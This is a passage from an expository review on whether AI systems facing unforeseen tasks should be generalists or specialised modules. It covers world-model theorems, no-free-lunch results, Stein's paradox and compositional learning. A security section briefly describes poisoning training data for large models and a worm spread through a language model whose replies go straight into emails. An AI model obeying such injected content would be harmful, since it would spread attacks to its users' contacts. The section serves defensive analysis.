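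The estimate comes from a series of bets. For example, a sticky drawer might open with probability P each time the agent pulls it. To meet its goal, the agent must either press a red button and then have the drawer open on at most k of the next 50 pulls, or press a blue button and have it open on more than k. The buttons only commit the agent to one side of the bet. A competent agent picks the likelier side, so it switches from blue to red as k rises past the typical number of openings. If it switches at about k = 35, P is about 35/50, or 0.7. With δ = 0.1, the agent can pick the wrong side only when the odds are closer than about 53 to 47.

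This goal has a depth of 101 because choosing the button is one sub-goal and each of the 50 pulls adds two: pulling the drawer and getting the required result. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07. Nearly all of that is ordinary sampling variation, since the share of 50 pulls that open such a drawer has a standard deviation of 0.07.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Limit on the error |
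|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 has about the same limit as one that achieves nine-tenths at depth 101. The formula gives much less assurance about rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to about 2.5%, so a fairly competent agent might treat the event as impossible. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants protection against rare but damaging failures.

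To estimate one probability, the proof requires the agent to be good at only about n simple bets like those on the drawer, not at every goal of depth n. Richens and colleagues conclude that some sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge of an environment to plan, in principle, for any goal in it. That is encouraging for builders who can't list future tasks. But the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, and an agent could have that information without being able to plan with it.

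The goals must extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about its next step without having a world model. Their main theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent always sees the current state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which would be impossible if, for example, a broken vase stayed broken.

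In a test of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about δ. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work on causal models to show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If a kettle's light and heater always come on together, an agent can plan for any goal involving the kettle without knowing whether one causes the other. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent can't tell whether the water will still boil unless it knows that the light doesn't operate the heater.

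### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that chooses between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the drawer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies by requiring δ to be below 0.5. The limit on the error is somewhat looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1,001.

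The extension also covers agents that can't see the current state, even if every state looks identical to them, because the goals still refer to the true state. An agent that never sees whether the drawer opens has to choose a button at the start, and to choose well it has to know how often the drawer opens. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it did. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden world. Adding a penalty for slow success might also make the theorem false, since its proof relies on an agent that wanders at random for as long as it takes.

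Simpler goals are enough when the agent's choices aren't random. Each goal offers a choice between just two sequences of outcomes, such as the drawer opening on the first pull or staying shut on the first three. If the chance of the drawer opening on each pull is P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to an opening on the first pull (0.34 against 0.30), but prefers the opening to four failures in a row (0.30 against 0.24). An outsider who sees only these two choices can work out that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

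### Memory of what the agent can no longer see

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states with bets about what the agent will observe, and requires only low average regret across the bets. Here regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible chance of success. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent takes the worse side with probability w, its regret is:

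w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

A wrong bet adds more to regret when the margin m, the distance of the event's probability from 50%, is larger. An agent with low average regret therefore can't make many wrong bets on events that are far from 50–50. For example, m is 0.3 for an event that is 80% likely, and an agent that bets the wrong way a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.075.

Suppose a robot is in front of a closed dishwasher. Earlier, it either heard a full cycle run or saw the owner load dirty plates, but the dishwasher now looks the same in both cases. The dishes are 80% likely to be clean in the first case and 20% likely in the second. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and its regret averages 0.375 whichever way it bets. To keep its regret low, it therefore has to remember whether it heard the cycle or saw the plates being loaded. *What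 Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a similar agent, which observes only its own history and so has to keep any knowledge of its world in memory.

Even-odds bets show only whether an event is more likely than not, because an optimal agent bets the same way on a 60% event and a 90% event. Nayebi proves that these bets can't reveal the probabilities themselves. Bets at different odds can, because they have different cut-offs, as the order to bring a tablet and the question about the missed dose did. With ten evenly spaced cut-offs and no regret, the typical error in a recovered probability is at most 0.05.

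### What informational modularity means

Nayebi also considers tasks that fall into separate blocks, such as cooking, cleaning and managing medicines. The result, which Nayebi calls informational modularity, might seem to prove that a capable agent needs a module for each block. Its actual content is an inequality for each block i:

qᵢ ≤ 2δ̄ / (pᵢ × c)

The left side, qᵢ, is defined for a random task from block i and two histories that end with the same observation. It is the probability that the agent's memory merges the histories even though the task calls for opposite bets in the two cases, both with a margin of at least γ. On the right, δ̄ is the agent's average regret over all blocks, pᵢ is the share of tasks from block i, and c is 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

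The proof applies the memory requirement to each block separately. Overall regret is the weighted average of the blocks' regrets, so no block's regret can exceed δ̄ / pᵢ. An agent with low overall regret must therefore keep most of the distinctions that each common block needs. "Modularity" here means only that the requirement holds block by block. A single network that spread every fact across all its neurons would satisfy it, and so would separate modules. Nayebi suggests that modular specialisation should emerge in capable systems of many designs, but this result doesn't establish that.

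The requirement weakens as a block becomes rarer. If average regret is 0.01 and γ is 0.3, the limits are:

| Block's share of tasks | Limit on harmful merging |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 2% | No limit |

An agent could perform very well on average even after discarding everything that the rarest block needs. Good average scores on expected tasks are therefore little evidence that a system has kept what it needs for unusual ones.

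### When a generalist strictly beats a specialist

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) compares generalists and specialists directly. It analyses which states of the world a language model treats alike. If two states would lead to the same next words in every text belonging to a task, a model can merge them without doing worse on that task. The simplest model with no avoidable loss merges all such states.

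A customer-service model that only resets passwords can treat customers on free and paid plans alike. But suppose that in a billing task, the next word at some point is "refund" 90% of the time for customers on paid plans and 10% of the time for those on free plans. If the two groups are equally common, a model that doesn't distinguish them can do no better than predict 50% for both. Its average prediction loss on that word is then 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that does distinguish them, so merging the groups adds 0.53 bits of loss.

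Dalla Riva proves that a generalist does strictly better than a specialist under three conditions:

1. The generalist has no avoidable loss on an equal mixture of all the tasks, so it keeps every distinction that any of them needs.
2. The specialist merges two states that another task distinguishes.
3. That other task comes up in use.

The advantage may be very small, averaging about 0.005 bits per word if only one word in 100 depends on the customer's plan. The proof also assumes that each model predicts as well as its distinctions allow.

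The first condition assumes much of what the hedging argument needs to show. A generalist that satisfies it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task, so the specialists could never do better than the generalist in the coverage formula. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real generalist can achieve this, which depends on its capacity and training. The theorem also compares the generalist with a single specialist working outside its own task. If the system had a perfect specialist for every task and always chose the right one, the specialists would do as well as the generalist.

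A generalist with limited capacity can also merge states. Dalla Riva models this with a penalty β for each bit of information a model keeps about the state of the world. Separating two equally common groups of customers takes one bit, so it is worthwhile only if it improves predictions by more than β. The password specialist gains nothing from the distinction and drops it for any positive β. The generalist rarely needs the distinction, so it drops it once β exceeds about 0.005 bits. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training follows this rule exactly, but if it does something similar, generalists will tend to lose distinctions that matter only to rare tasks.

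Prompting can't restore distinctions that a model has lost. If a model with fixed weights responds identically to two states in every context, no instruction or worked example can make it tell them apart. Longer reasoning can only help it use distinctions it already has.

### One network or many parts

These theorems concern the information in a whole system, which can be spread across several parts. In the tablet example, one module could answer questions and another could fetch tablets, with each storing one of two possible notes. For the three kinds of morning, the question module would record "taken", "missed" and "missed", and the fetching module would record "refuse", "refuse" and "bring". The two notes together distinguish all three kinds, so the pair holds the full posterior although neither module does.

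In Dalla Riva's analysis, a mixture of experts with fixed weights counts as a single system and can be the generalist. A system that changes its weights for each task falls outside the analysis because it may merge different states each time. Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and store no more than those tests require, they must store the same distinctions, though perhaps in different codes. The proof does not depend on how either agent is built.

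The part of the system that handles a new task must be able to read the information it needs. A new module for phoning the pharmacist could respond differently to each kind of morning only if it could read both notes. If modules can't read each other's notes, the system has the information but can't use it for the new task. The theorems are therefore a reason to give a modular system facing unknown tasks a shared memory, or at least interfaces that pass on more than the present tasks require.

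Keeping everything would take a lot of memory. If a robot tracks 20 yes-or-no facts about a home, there are about a million possible combinations, and a full posterior assigns a probability to each. Twenty probabilities would be enough if the facts were independent, but facts about a home are often related, such as whether a tap is running and whether the floor is wet. A specialist that needs only one of the facts can store a single probability. A general system in a real home has to merge some combinations, and builders who can't list its future tasks don't know which ones are safe to merge.

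### Distinctions that no task tests

The tablet robot can handle any request that depends on whether its owner missed the dose. If the owner asks what time they took it, the three notes are useless, because neither of the expected requests depended on the time and the smallest sufficient memory left it out. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this type can force an agent to keep a distinction that its goals never test. As with the epistemic POMDP, the guarantee covers only the possibilities that someone included at the start.

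The theorems therefore help most with tasks that are new but depend on familiar facts. A builder doesn't need to list every future task, only the facts those tasks might depend on, which may be a much shorter list. For wholly unforeseen tasks, the builder may not know which facts to list. Dalla Riva shows that training may not even determine how a system will behave in such cases, because two models can be equally good on every training task and still give different answers in a context that training never included.

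Small experiments show the same pattern. Dalla Riva trained several small models on English, French and German text. The models predicted Italian and Finnish less well than the three training languages, and did worst on the Voynich manuscript, which is written in an otherwise unknown script. They also disagreed with one another most on the manuscript.

Broad training can help indirectly, because adding tasks can only increase the number of distinctions a system needs. In another experiment, Dalla Riva trained small models on program code and varied how much of it included brackets. The models never received labels showing whether the brackets matched. Dalla Riva measured how much better they predicted valid code than code with scrambled brackets. The advantage was approximately zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when 10% of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did.

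## The case for specialisation and the no-free-lunch theorem

Builders who face unknown tasks would have little reason to use specialists if a generalist could match each one on its own task. Advocates of specialisation doubt that it can, and many cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what any general-purpose method can achieve. The theorem is sound, but it limits specialists just as much, so the case for specialisation has to rest on other arguments, such as limited resources and security.

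### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, analyse algorithms that search for the best option in a large set, such as the best oven temperature for a loaf of bread. A problem f gives each option a score. The algorithm tests one option at a time and uses the scores so far to choose the next test. The numbers of options and possible scores are finite, and repeated tests of the same option don't count. For any two algorithms A and B and any number of tests m:

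Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

Both sums run over every possible problem f. Φ is any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found so far, and E(Φ | f, m, A) is its expected value after A has made m tests on f. All algorithms therefore have the same average performance, so one that beats random search on some problems must do worse than it on others.

Suppose an oven has three temperature settings, each of which makes either good or bad bread, so there are eight possible ovens. One baker starts with the middle setting and turns the heat up if the bread is bad, while another turns it down. With two tests, each baker finds a good setting in six of the eight ovens. No other rule can do better, because an untested setting is equally likely to be good or bad however the earlier loaves turned out.

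In a real oven, bread usually gets better as the temperature approaches some ideal, then worse beyond it. Five different scores can be assigned to five settings in 120 ways, and only 16 of them have a single peak. A baker who knows there is only one peak can test the middle setting and its two neighbours, and stop if both neighbours are worse.

The theorem doesn't hold for a set containing only those 16 problems. According to results collected on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, it holds for a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling any problem's scores among the options produces a problem that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint proved that sets with this property are a negligible share of all sets, and argued that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

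### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gives a similar result for systems that learn from labelled examples. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same average error rate on inputs that were not in the training data. The result excludes training inputs because a system could do well on those just by memorising them.

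A very small case is easy to prove. Suppose a robot has trained on some dishwashers and now has to judge whether the dishes in two others are clean or dirty. There are four possible combinations, all equally likely. If the robot predicts "clean" for the first and "dirty" for the second, it scores as follows:

| True state of the two dishwashers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Clean, clean | 1 |
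| Clean, dirty | 2 |
| Dirty, clean | 0 |
| Dirty, dirty | 1 |

The average is one correct answer out of two. Every other pair of predictions has the same average, because whichever label the robot predicts for a dishwasher, it is right in two of the four cases. Training doesn't help, because all four cases are still equally likely after the robot has seen the other dishwashers. The same reasoning gives an average of n/2 correct answers for n unseen inputs.

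Specialists and generalists both average 0.50 across all possible yes-or-no labellings, the same as a coin toss. This also weakens the hedging argument, because the generalist in the coverage example, which scores 0.80 on every task, could not exist if the tasks were all possible labellings. Expecting general capability to help with unknown tasks therefore means assuming that those tasks will resemble familiar ones in some way.

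The no-free-lunch theorem supports specialists less than a textbook picture of it suggests. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) plots the performance of a general-purpose classifier and its rivals over all possible distributions of data, with the same area under every curve, so a specialist's high peak has to come with low scores elsewhere. But the plot doesn't show which distributions a builder will meet. The generalist could be ahead on every task that anyone will ever set, and behind only on the rest. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that the theorem's actual lesson is that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions, and that people often wrongly cite it as proof that one model can't be best at everything.

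### What real tasks have in common

One reply to the theorem is that real tasks aren't a random sample of all possible tasks. Wolpert (2020) agrees in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, and describes the uniform average over all problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. An algorithm's expected performance is the average of its performance on each problem, weighted by how likely that problem is, so an algorithm does well if it suits the likely problems.

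However, knowing that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to choose an algorithm. Suppose the robot has found clean dishes in one dishwasher and has to predict the state of two more. In one household, both are clean 40% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 20% of the time. Predicting "clean" for both averages 1.2 correct answers, and predicting "dirty" for both averages 0.8. In a household where the owner tends to fill two machines while emptying the third, predicting "dirty" for both could be better.

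Wolpert uses the example of cross-validation, the standard way to choose among models. A researcher tests each model on data withheld from training and keeps the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst, yet over all possible worlds it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Anyone who refuses to use it is therefore assuming something about the real world that rules it out. Wolpert notes that no one has managed to state this assumption formally.

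Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, propose that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list of results. The share of strings that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. The theorem's uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of data with no pattern to learn. Real datasets compress far more than such data.

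If many kinds of data are simple, a learner that prefers simple explanations should work on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with networks designed for photographs. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the images lacked the visual structure these networks are built to exploit. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and a mathematical limit on their error, based only on their simplicity, came close to the actual error. In another experiment, language models with random weights and no training were far more likely to produce short repeating patterns than irregular sequences.

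Wolpert had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that some algorithms do beat others if simpler problems are more likely. To Wolpert, this only replaces one assumption about the world with another, which is consistent with the theorem. Both sides are right, because the theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, and the compression results are good evidence that a preference for simplicity suits much of the data people collect. But those results can't guarantee that the next task will also be simple, or simple in a way the system can use. For example, Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't carry out many simple procedures because they do a limited amount of computing for each input.

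Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network for each table. The network that predicted airline delays was a specialist, even though the method that produced it was general. Their results therefore support using one learning method for many tasks, but don't establish that one trained system should do them all. They also calculate that someone who tests 100 million models on 20,000 withheld examples and picks the best can be 99% sure that its error on new data is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Choosing a specialist can therefore be automatic if labelled examples exist, but there may be none for a task nobody foresaw.

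### "General" and "universal"

The same question of which tasks count led to a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote Goldfeder's paper on specialisation, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and gave chess as an example, saying that people play it badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

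The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the tasks it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models approximate such a system. Elon Musk publicly agreed.

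Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and deny that humans are universal or general. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

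Any real system can perform only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. A robot might track 20 yes-or-no facts about a home, which have about a million combinations. If a task consists of giving a yes-or-no answer for each combination, there are about 2 to the power of a million possible tasks, and a system needs about a million bits of memory to be able to represent any given one. Each extra fact doubles the memory required, so any real system soon has far too little. But nearly all of these tasks are random lists of answers that nobody would want, so a system could fail at almost all of them and still do almost everything people ask of it.

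Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, since even a cheap laptop with unlimited storage could compute anything computable. Neither definition helps builders work out what a system can learn in a few days from a realistic amount of data, which is what they need to know. Hassabis's better point is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. That is evidence of ability far outside what evolution prepared people for, though the work took many specialists and a long time.

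### Fast adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. To build one, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, because they think adapting to many tasks requires generic knowledge. They also favour world models, which would let the system plan for tasks it hasn't practised.

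They are therefore closer to the defenders of generality than their title suggests. If generality means the ability to learn, their ideal system would be extremely general. They say their definition is most similar to that of François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but one of their main objections is to calling this "general". They also accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. In their view, the builders of a protein-folding system may need to know less and less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

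Researchers still disagree about whether one trained system should keep many skills at once. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a general learning process that produces specialists, and would combine those specialists where necessary. Such a system adapts to an unknown task after the task arrives, so the plan depends on how long adaptation takes.

The scores from the coverage example give a rough limit on how long a system can take to learn a new task. Suppose it scores 0.10 while learning and 0.95 afterwards, and a generalist scores 0.80 from the start. Adapting is better only if learning takes up less than about 18% of the times the task comes up. A robot can therefore use 17 attempts to learn a chore that comes up 100 times, but even one is too many if the chore comes up only five times. Practice in simulation would relax this limit, but a robot that finds a pan on fire has no time to learn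 by either method.

### Limited resources and negative transfer

Goldfeder and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping trained systems narrow, the first being that resources are finite. If a builder divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that attempts everything. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem does not depend on limited energy. Wolpert and Macready explicitly leave running time out of their results, and even with unlimited computing power, all algorithms would still perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

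The argument for specialisation works on its own if learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose instead that each household chore requires 10 hours of training in general skills such as grasping, and 2 hours of training specific to the chore. Training 100 specialists from scratch takes 1,200 hours, while a system that learns the general skills once needs only 210. A builder who spent all 210 hours on towels would probably get a better towel-folder, but would have nothing for the other 99 chores. The builder could also produce 100 specialists in 210 hours by training the general skills once and copying them into each.

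Demand also limits how far specialisation can go. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use Adam Smith's example of a pin factory, which divided the work into 18 operations and so made far more pins than a craftsman could. Smith noted that this is profitable only if there is a large enough market for the extra pins. A module for a chore that comes up once a year may never be used enough to justify building it. A set of specialised modules is therefore most likely to have gaps among rare tasks, which its builders are also least likely to foresee.

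The second reason is negative transfer, which occurs when adding one task to training worsens performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 overview by Ruder and describe two causes. Tasks can compete for the network's limited capacity, or they can push the same weights in opposite directions. If one task needs a weight of +1 and another needs −1, joint training may settle on 0, which works for neither task.

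Sharing can also help, and a simple case shows where the balance lies. Suppose a robot has to estimate how hard to pull two kinds of drawer, and has one measurement for each, with a noise variance of 1. If it treats the drawers separately, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If it uses the average of the two measurements for both drawers, the variance falls to 0.5, but each estimate is now off by half the true difference d between the drawers. The expected squared error is then:

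0.5 + d²/4

This is below 1 if d is less than about 1.4, so sharing helps when the drawers are similar and hurts when they are very different. With 100 measurements of each drawer, the cut-off for d falls to about 0.14, so more data favours specialists. An unfamiliar task starts with very little data, which favours sharing, but it may also be very different from the others, which favours a specialist.

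Negative transfer isn't inevitable either. A system with enough capacity could recognise the type of drawer and learn a separate force for each. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that joint training can improve performance when tasks have a common structure. They predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist such as AlphaFold unless it develops specialised parts internally, and they regard mixtures of experts as evidence for this. That is a large exception, because if a broad system can avoid conflicts by forming its own specialised parts, negative transfer is much more a reason to design it carefully than a reason not to build it.

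### Stein's paradox

Statisticians have a stronger argument for learning jointly, which applies even if the problems are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues include it among the arguments against their own position. Suppose someone has to estimate three or more unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each. The natural method is to use each measurement as the estimate. Stein's paradox is that a method that combines all the measurements has a lower expected total error, whatever the true values are.

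The best-known version is the James–Stein estimator:

estimate of quantity i = [1 − (p − 2)σ² / S] × xᵢ

Here p is the number of quantities, xᵢ is the measurement of quantity i, and S is the sum of the squared measurements. The noise in each measurement is independent and normally distributed, with variance σ². The formula moves every measurement towards zero, and moves them all further if they are small compared with the noise.

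Suppose the measurements are 3, 1 and −2, and σ² is 1. S is 14, so the formula multiplies each measurement by 13/14 and gives estimates of about 2.79, 0.93 and −1.86. If the true values are 2, 1 and −1, the total squared error falls from 2 to about 1.36. The second estimate gets slightly worse because that measurement was exactly right.

The guarantee covers only the total, averaged over the noise, and an unusual quantity can do much worse than it would alone. Take ten quantities with a noise variance of 1, where nine have a true value of 0 and the tenth has a true value of 6:

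| | Expected squared error, separate estimates | Expected squared error, James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine ordinary quantities | 1 | 0.7 |
| The unusual quantity | 1 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 8.5 |

Estimates of the nine ordinary quantities improve, while the estimate of the unusual one gets worse. A builder who wants a good average should accept this, but it is a poor choice for someone worried about rare and dangerous failures. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the true values. If all ten were 0, the total expected squared error would fall from 10 to 2. If their squares added up to 1,000, it would fall only to about 9.9. Stein's paradox therefore proves that learning jointly can always help a little in this setting, but a substantial improvement depends on guessing roughly where the true values lie.

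El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise two objections to using the paradox as an argument for general AI. First, it does not account for computation, and a system that learns from everything may need much more of it. They note that scientists, who could in principle learn from all the world's data, have organised themselves into specialised communities. Second, the paradox assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, but combining datasets can reveal private information about individuals, and an attacker who corrupts one dataset may affect every task that uses it. Recommendation systems learn from all their users together, which has given fake accounts great influence over what billions of people see.

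The harm a corrupted dataset does depends on the method. If a system estimated ten quantities by averaging all ten measurements, a fake measurement 100 too high would shift every estimate by 10. In the James–Stein formula, the same fake measurement would make S so large that the other nine measurements would move by less than 0.1%. The attacker could remove the benefit of sharing but couldn't do much damage to the other estimates.

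### Security and specification

Security is the most distinctive part of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' case. Training a broad system requires highly diverse data, which developers usually collect from the web, and this diversity makes malicious examples harder to find. A video of someone waving a knife would stand out in a collection of towel-folding videos but could easily go unnoticed among millions of clips of household activities.

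Large models are also harder to defend against poisoned data, because the main defences remove outliers, which are harder to recognise in a model with many parameters. If honest data have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, points typically lie about 1 away from the average in one dimension, but about 1,000 away in a million independent dimensions. If a filter removes only points that are unusually far out, an attacker who controls 1% of the data could shift the average by about 0.01 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

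Narrow modules are also easier to check. If engineers define exactly what a module should do, they can test it separately from the rest of the system, and in some cases prove that it works. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and a lot of software relies on it. Engineers can also build several independent versions of a narrow module, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the system.

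A clear definition also lets engineers give each module only the permissions it needs. A module that manages medicines might read the tablet schedule and open one drawer, but have no access to the internet or the front door. An attacker who controlled it could still hand out the wrong tablets, but couldn't unlock the door. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that limited permissions are not enough if other parts of the system act on a module's output without checking it. For instance, researchers have shown that attackers can spread a worm through a language model whose replies go straight into outgoing emails.

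These benefits come from two different kinds of narrowness. A huge language model that a company sells only as a translator is specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, and the company can restrict its permissions, but the model still has all the weaknesses that come from its size and training data. A small model trained only on translations would avoid many of those weaknesses but might translate less well.

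Narrow tasks can be hard to define, too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully specify what makes a good translation or recommendation. Researchers suspect that formally defining many such tasks would take more than a million lines of code, and for others, such as moderating social media, people disagree about what the system should do. In these cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how to make laws without listing them. For example, WeBuildAI lets donors, recipients and volunteers help decide where food donations go.

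### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

An unforeseen task is harder still, because nobody can specify it or test a module on it in advance. If the makers of a household robot never thought about floods, they won't have given any module permission to close the main water valve, so the robot won't shut off the water when the basement floods. A robot with access to every valve and switch could help, but a fault or an attacker could also do far more damage with it.

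Builders can still set some limits without knowing the task, such as capping the force a robot uses near people or requiring the owner's approval before it touches the water supply. Specifying who decides, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose, would also help, because the robot could ask for a permission that nobody thought to grant in advance. Such rules make a general system safer, but they don't give a specialised one the skills it lacks. The security argument is therefore strongest where failing to act does little harm, and weakest where someone urgently needs help with something new.

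El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn against taking specialisation too far. They borrow the term "hypertelia" from biology, where it describes an organ that has grown so large that it becomes a burden, such as a deer's oversized antlers. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon applied the idea to technology, because a tool that suits one setting too closely may stop working in any other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think automation increases this risk by allowing work to be divided into ever smaller pieces, and they leave open who or what should decide the job of each piece. When future tasks are unknown, that decision is partly a guess about which divisions will still make sense. For example, a robot with one module for towels and another for shirts may have no good way to fold a dressing gown.

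## When specialised modules can be combined to do new tasks

The robot with one module for towels and another for shirts might be able to fold a dressing gown if its builders had instead given it modules for finding an edge, laying cloth flat and making a fold. These would work on all three items, so the robot could do the new task by combining modules it already had, and none of them would need to be general-purpose.

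Small modules can in principle cover many tasks. A robot with ten modules that can use any three in a row, repeats included, has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible procedures, and an eleventh module adds 331 more. Most of these are useless, such as pouring, folding and pouring again, but the builders don't have to know in advance which ones will be useful.

Specialised modules can be combined to do a new task if the task breaks down into parts that the modules can already do. Each module also has to leave things in a state the next can work with. Finally, a person, a planning program or a router has to find the right combination.

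### A full bowl and a closed jar

Suppose the ten modules are find, pick up, put down, carry, open, close, pour, press, wipe and fold. The owner asks the robot to fill the cat's bowl from an open box of biscuits, which nobody trained it to do. It can do this by picking up the box, pouring, and putting the box down. This works only if the pick-up module leaves the top of the box free. If that module learned to grip boxes by the top, which is fine for carrying them, the grip would block the biscuits.

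The robot also has to find this sequence. Trying all 1,000 three-step procedures at a minute each would take about 17 hours, and trying all the six-step ones would take nearly two years. So the robot needs a rough understanding of what each module is for and what the owner wants. That understanding may have to be fairly general, in which case the modules reduce the need for general capability but don't remove it.

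The next week, the owner buys biscuits in a jar with a screw lid. None of the ten modules twists anything, so no sequence of them can open the jar. The robot needs an eleventh module, a person's help, or a component that can work out a new movement.

A missing module matters more when tasks are long. The table assumes that household tasks are random sequences of eleven kinds of step, that the robot has modules for ten of them, and that each module works 95% of the time, independently of the others.

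| Steps in the task | Procedures from ten modules | Share of tasks with no missing part | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 75% | 86% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 62% | 77% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 39% | 60% |

With all eleven modules, the robot would succeed on 86% of three-step tasks, compared with the generalist's 80% in the coverage example. If one module were missing and the robot scored 0.10 on tasks that need it, its average would fall to 67%. Real gaps are probably less harmful, because builders soon notice when a common step is missing. The generalist would also do worse on long tasks. Still, a few modules can cover many tasks only because each module is used in many of them, so even one missing module affects a large share of tasks.

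### Linking the parts in training

Engineers can write some modules by hand, but a neural network usually has to learn them from tasks that use several at once. *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines how many combinations of modules a network has to see before it can handle the remaining combinations.

In this set-up, a "teacher" network has a stock of modules, each a set of weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each task, the teacher adds a few modules together in certain proportions, and the resulting network produces examples. A "student" network of the same design learns from the examples without information about which modules the teacher used.

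Six modules can be paired in 15 ways. If the student trains only on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, it uses every module but will probably fail on the pair 1–6, because no task linked the first three modules with the last three. A network works equally well with its internal neurons in a different order, so the student may learn one order for modules 1 to 3 and another for modules 4 to 6. When it adds modules from the two groups, it combines neurons that don't correspond. A household robot would have a similar problem if half its modules measured positions from the door and the other half from the window.

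Adding the pair 3–4 to the training fixes the problem. Schug and colleagues prove that a student can do every combination if it matches the teacher perfectly in training, every module appears in training, and the training tasks form a connected chain. Five pairs are then enough for the student to do all 15, and larger mixtures too. With 100 modules, 99 pairs could be enough for all 4,950. The student needs only a few tasks from each pair, with the two modules mixed in different proportions.

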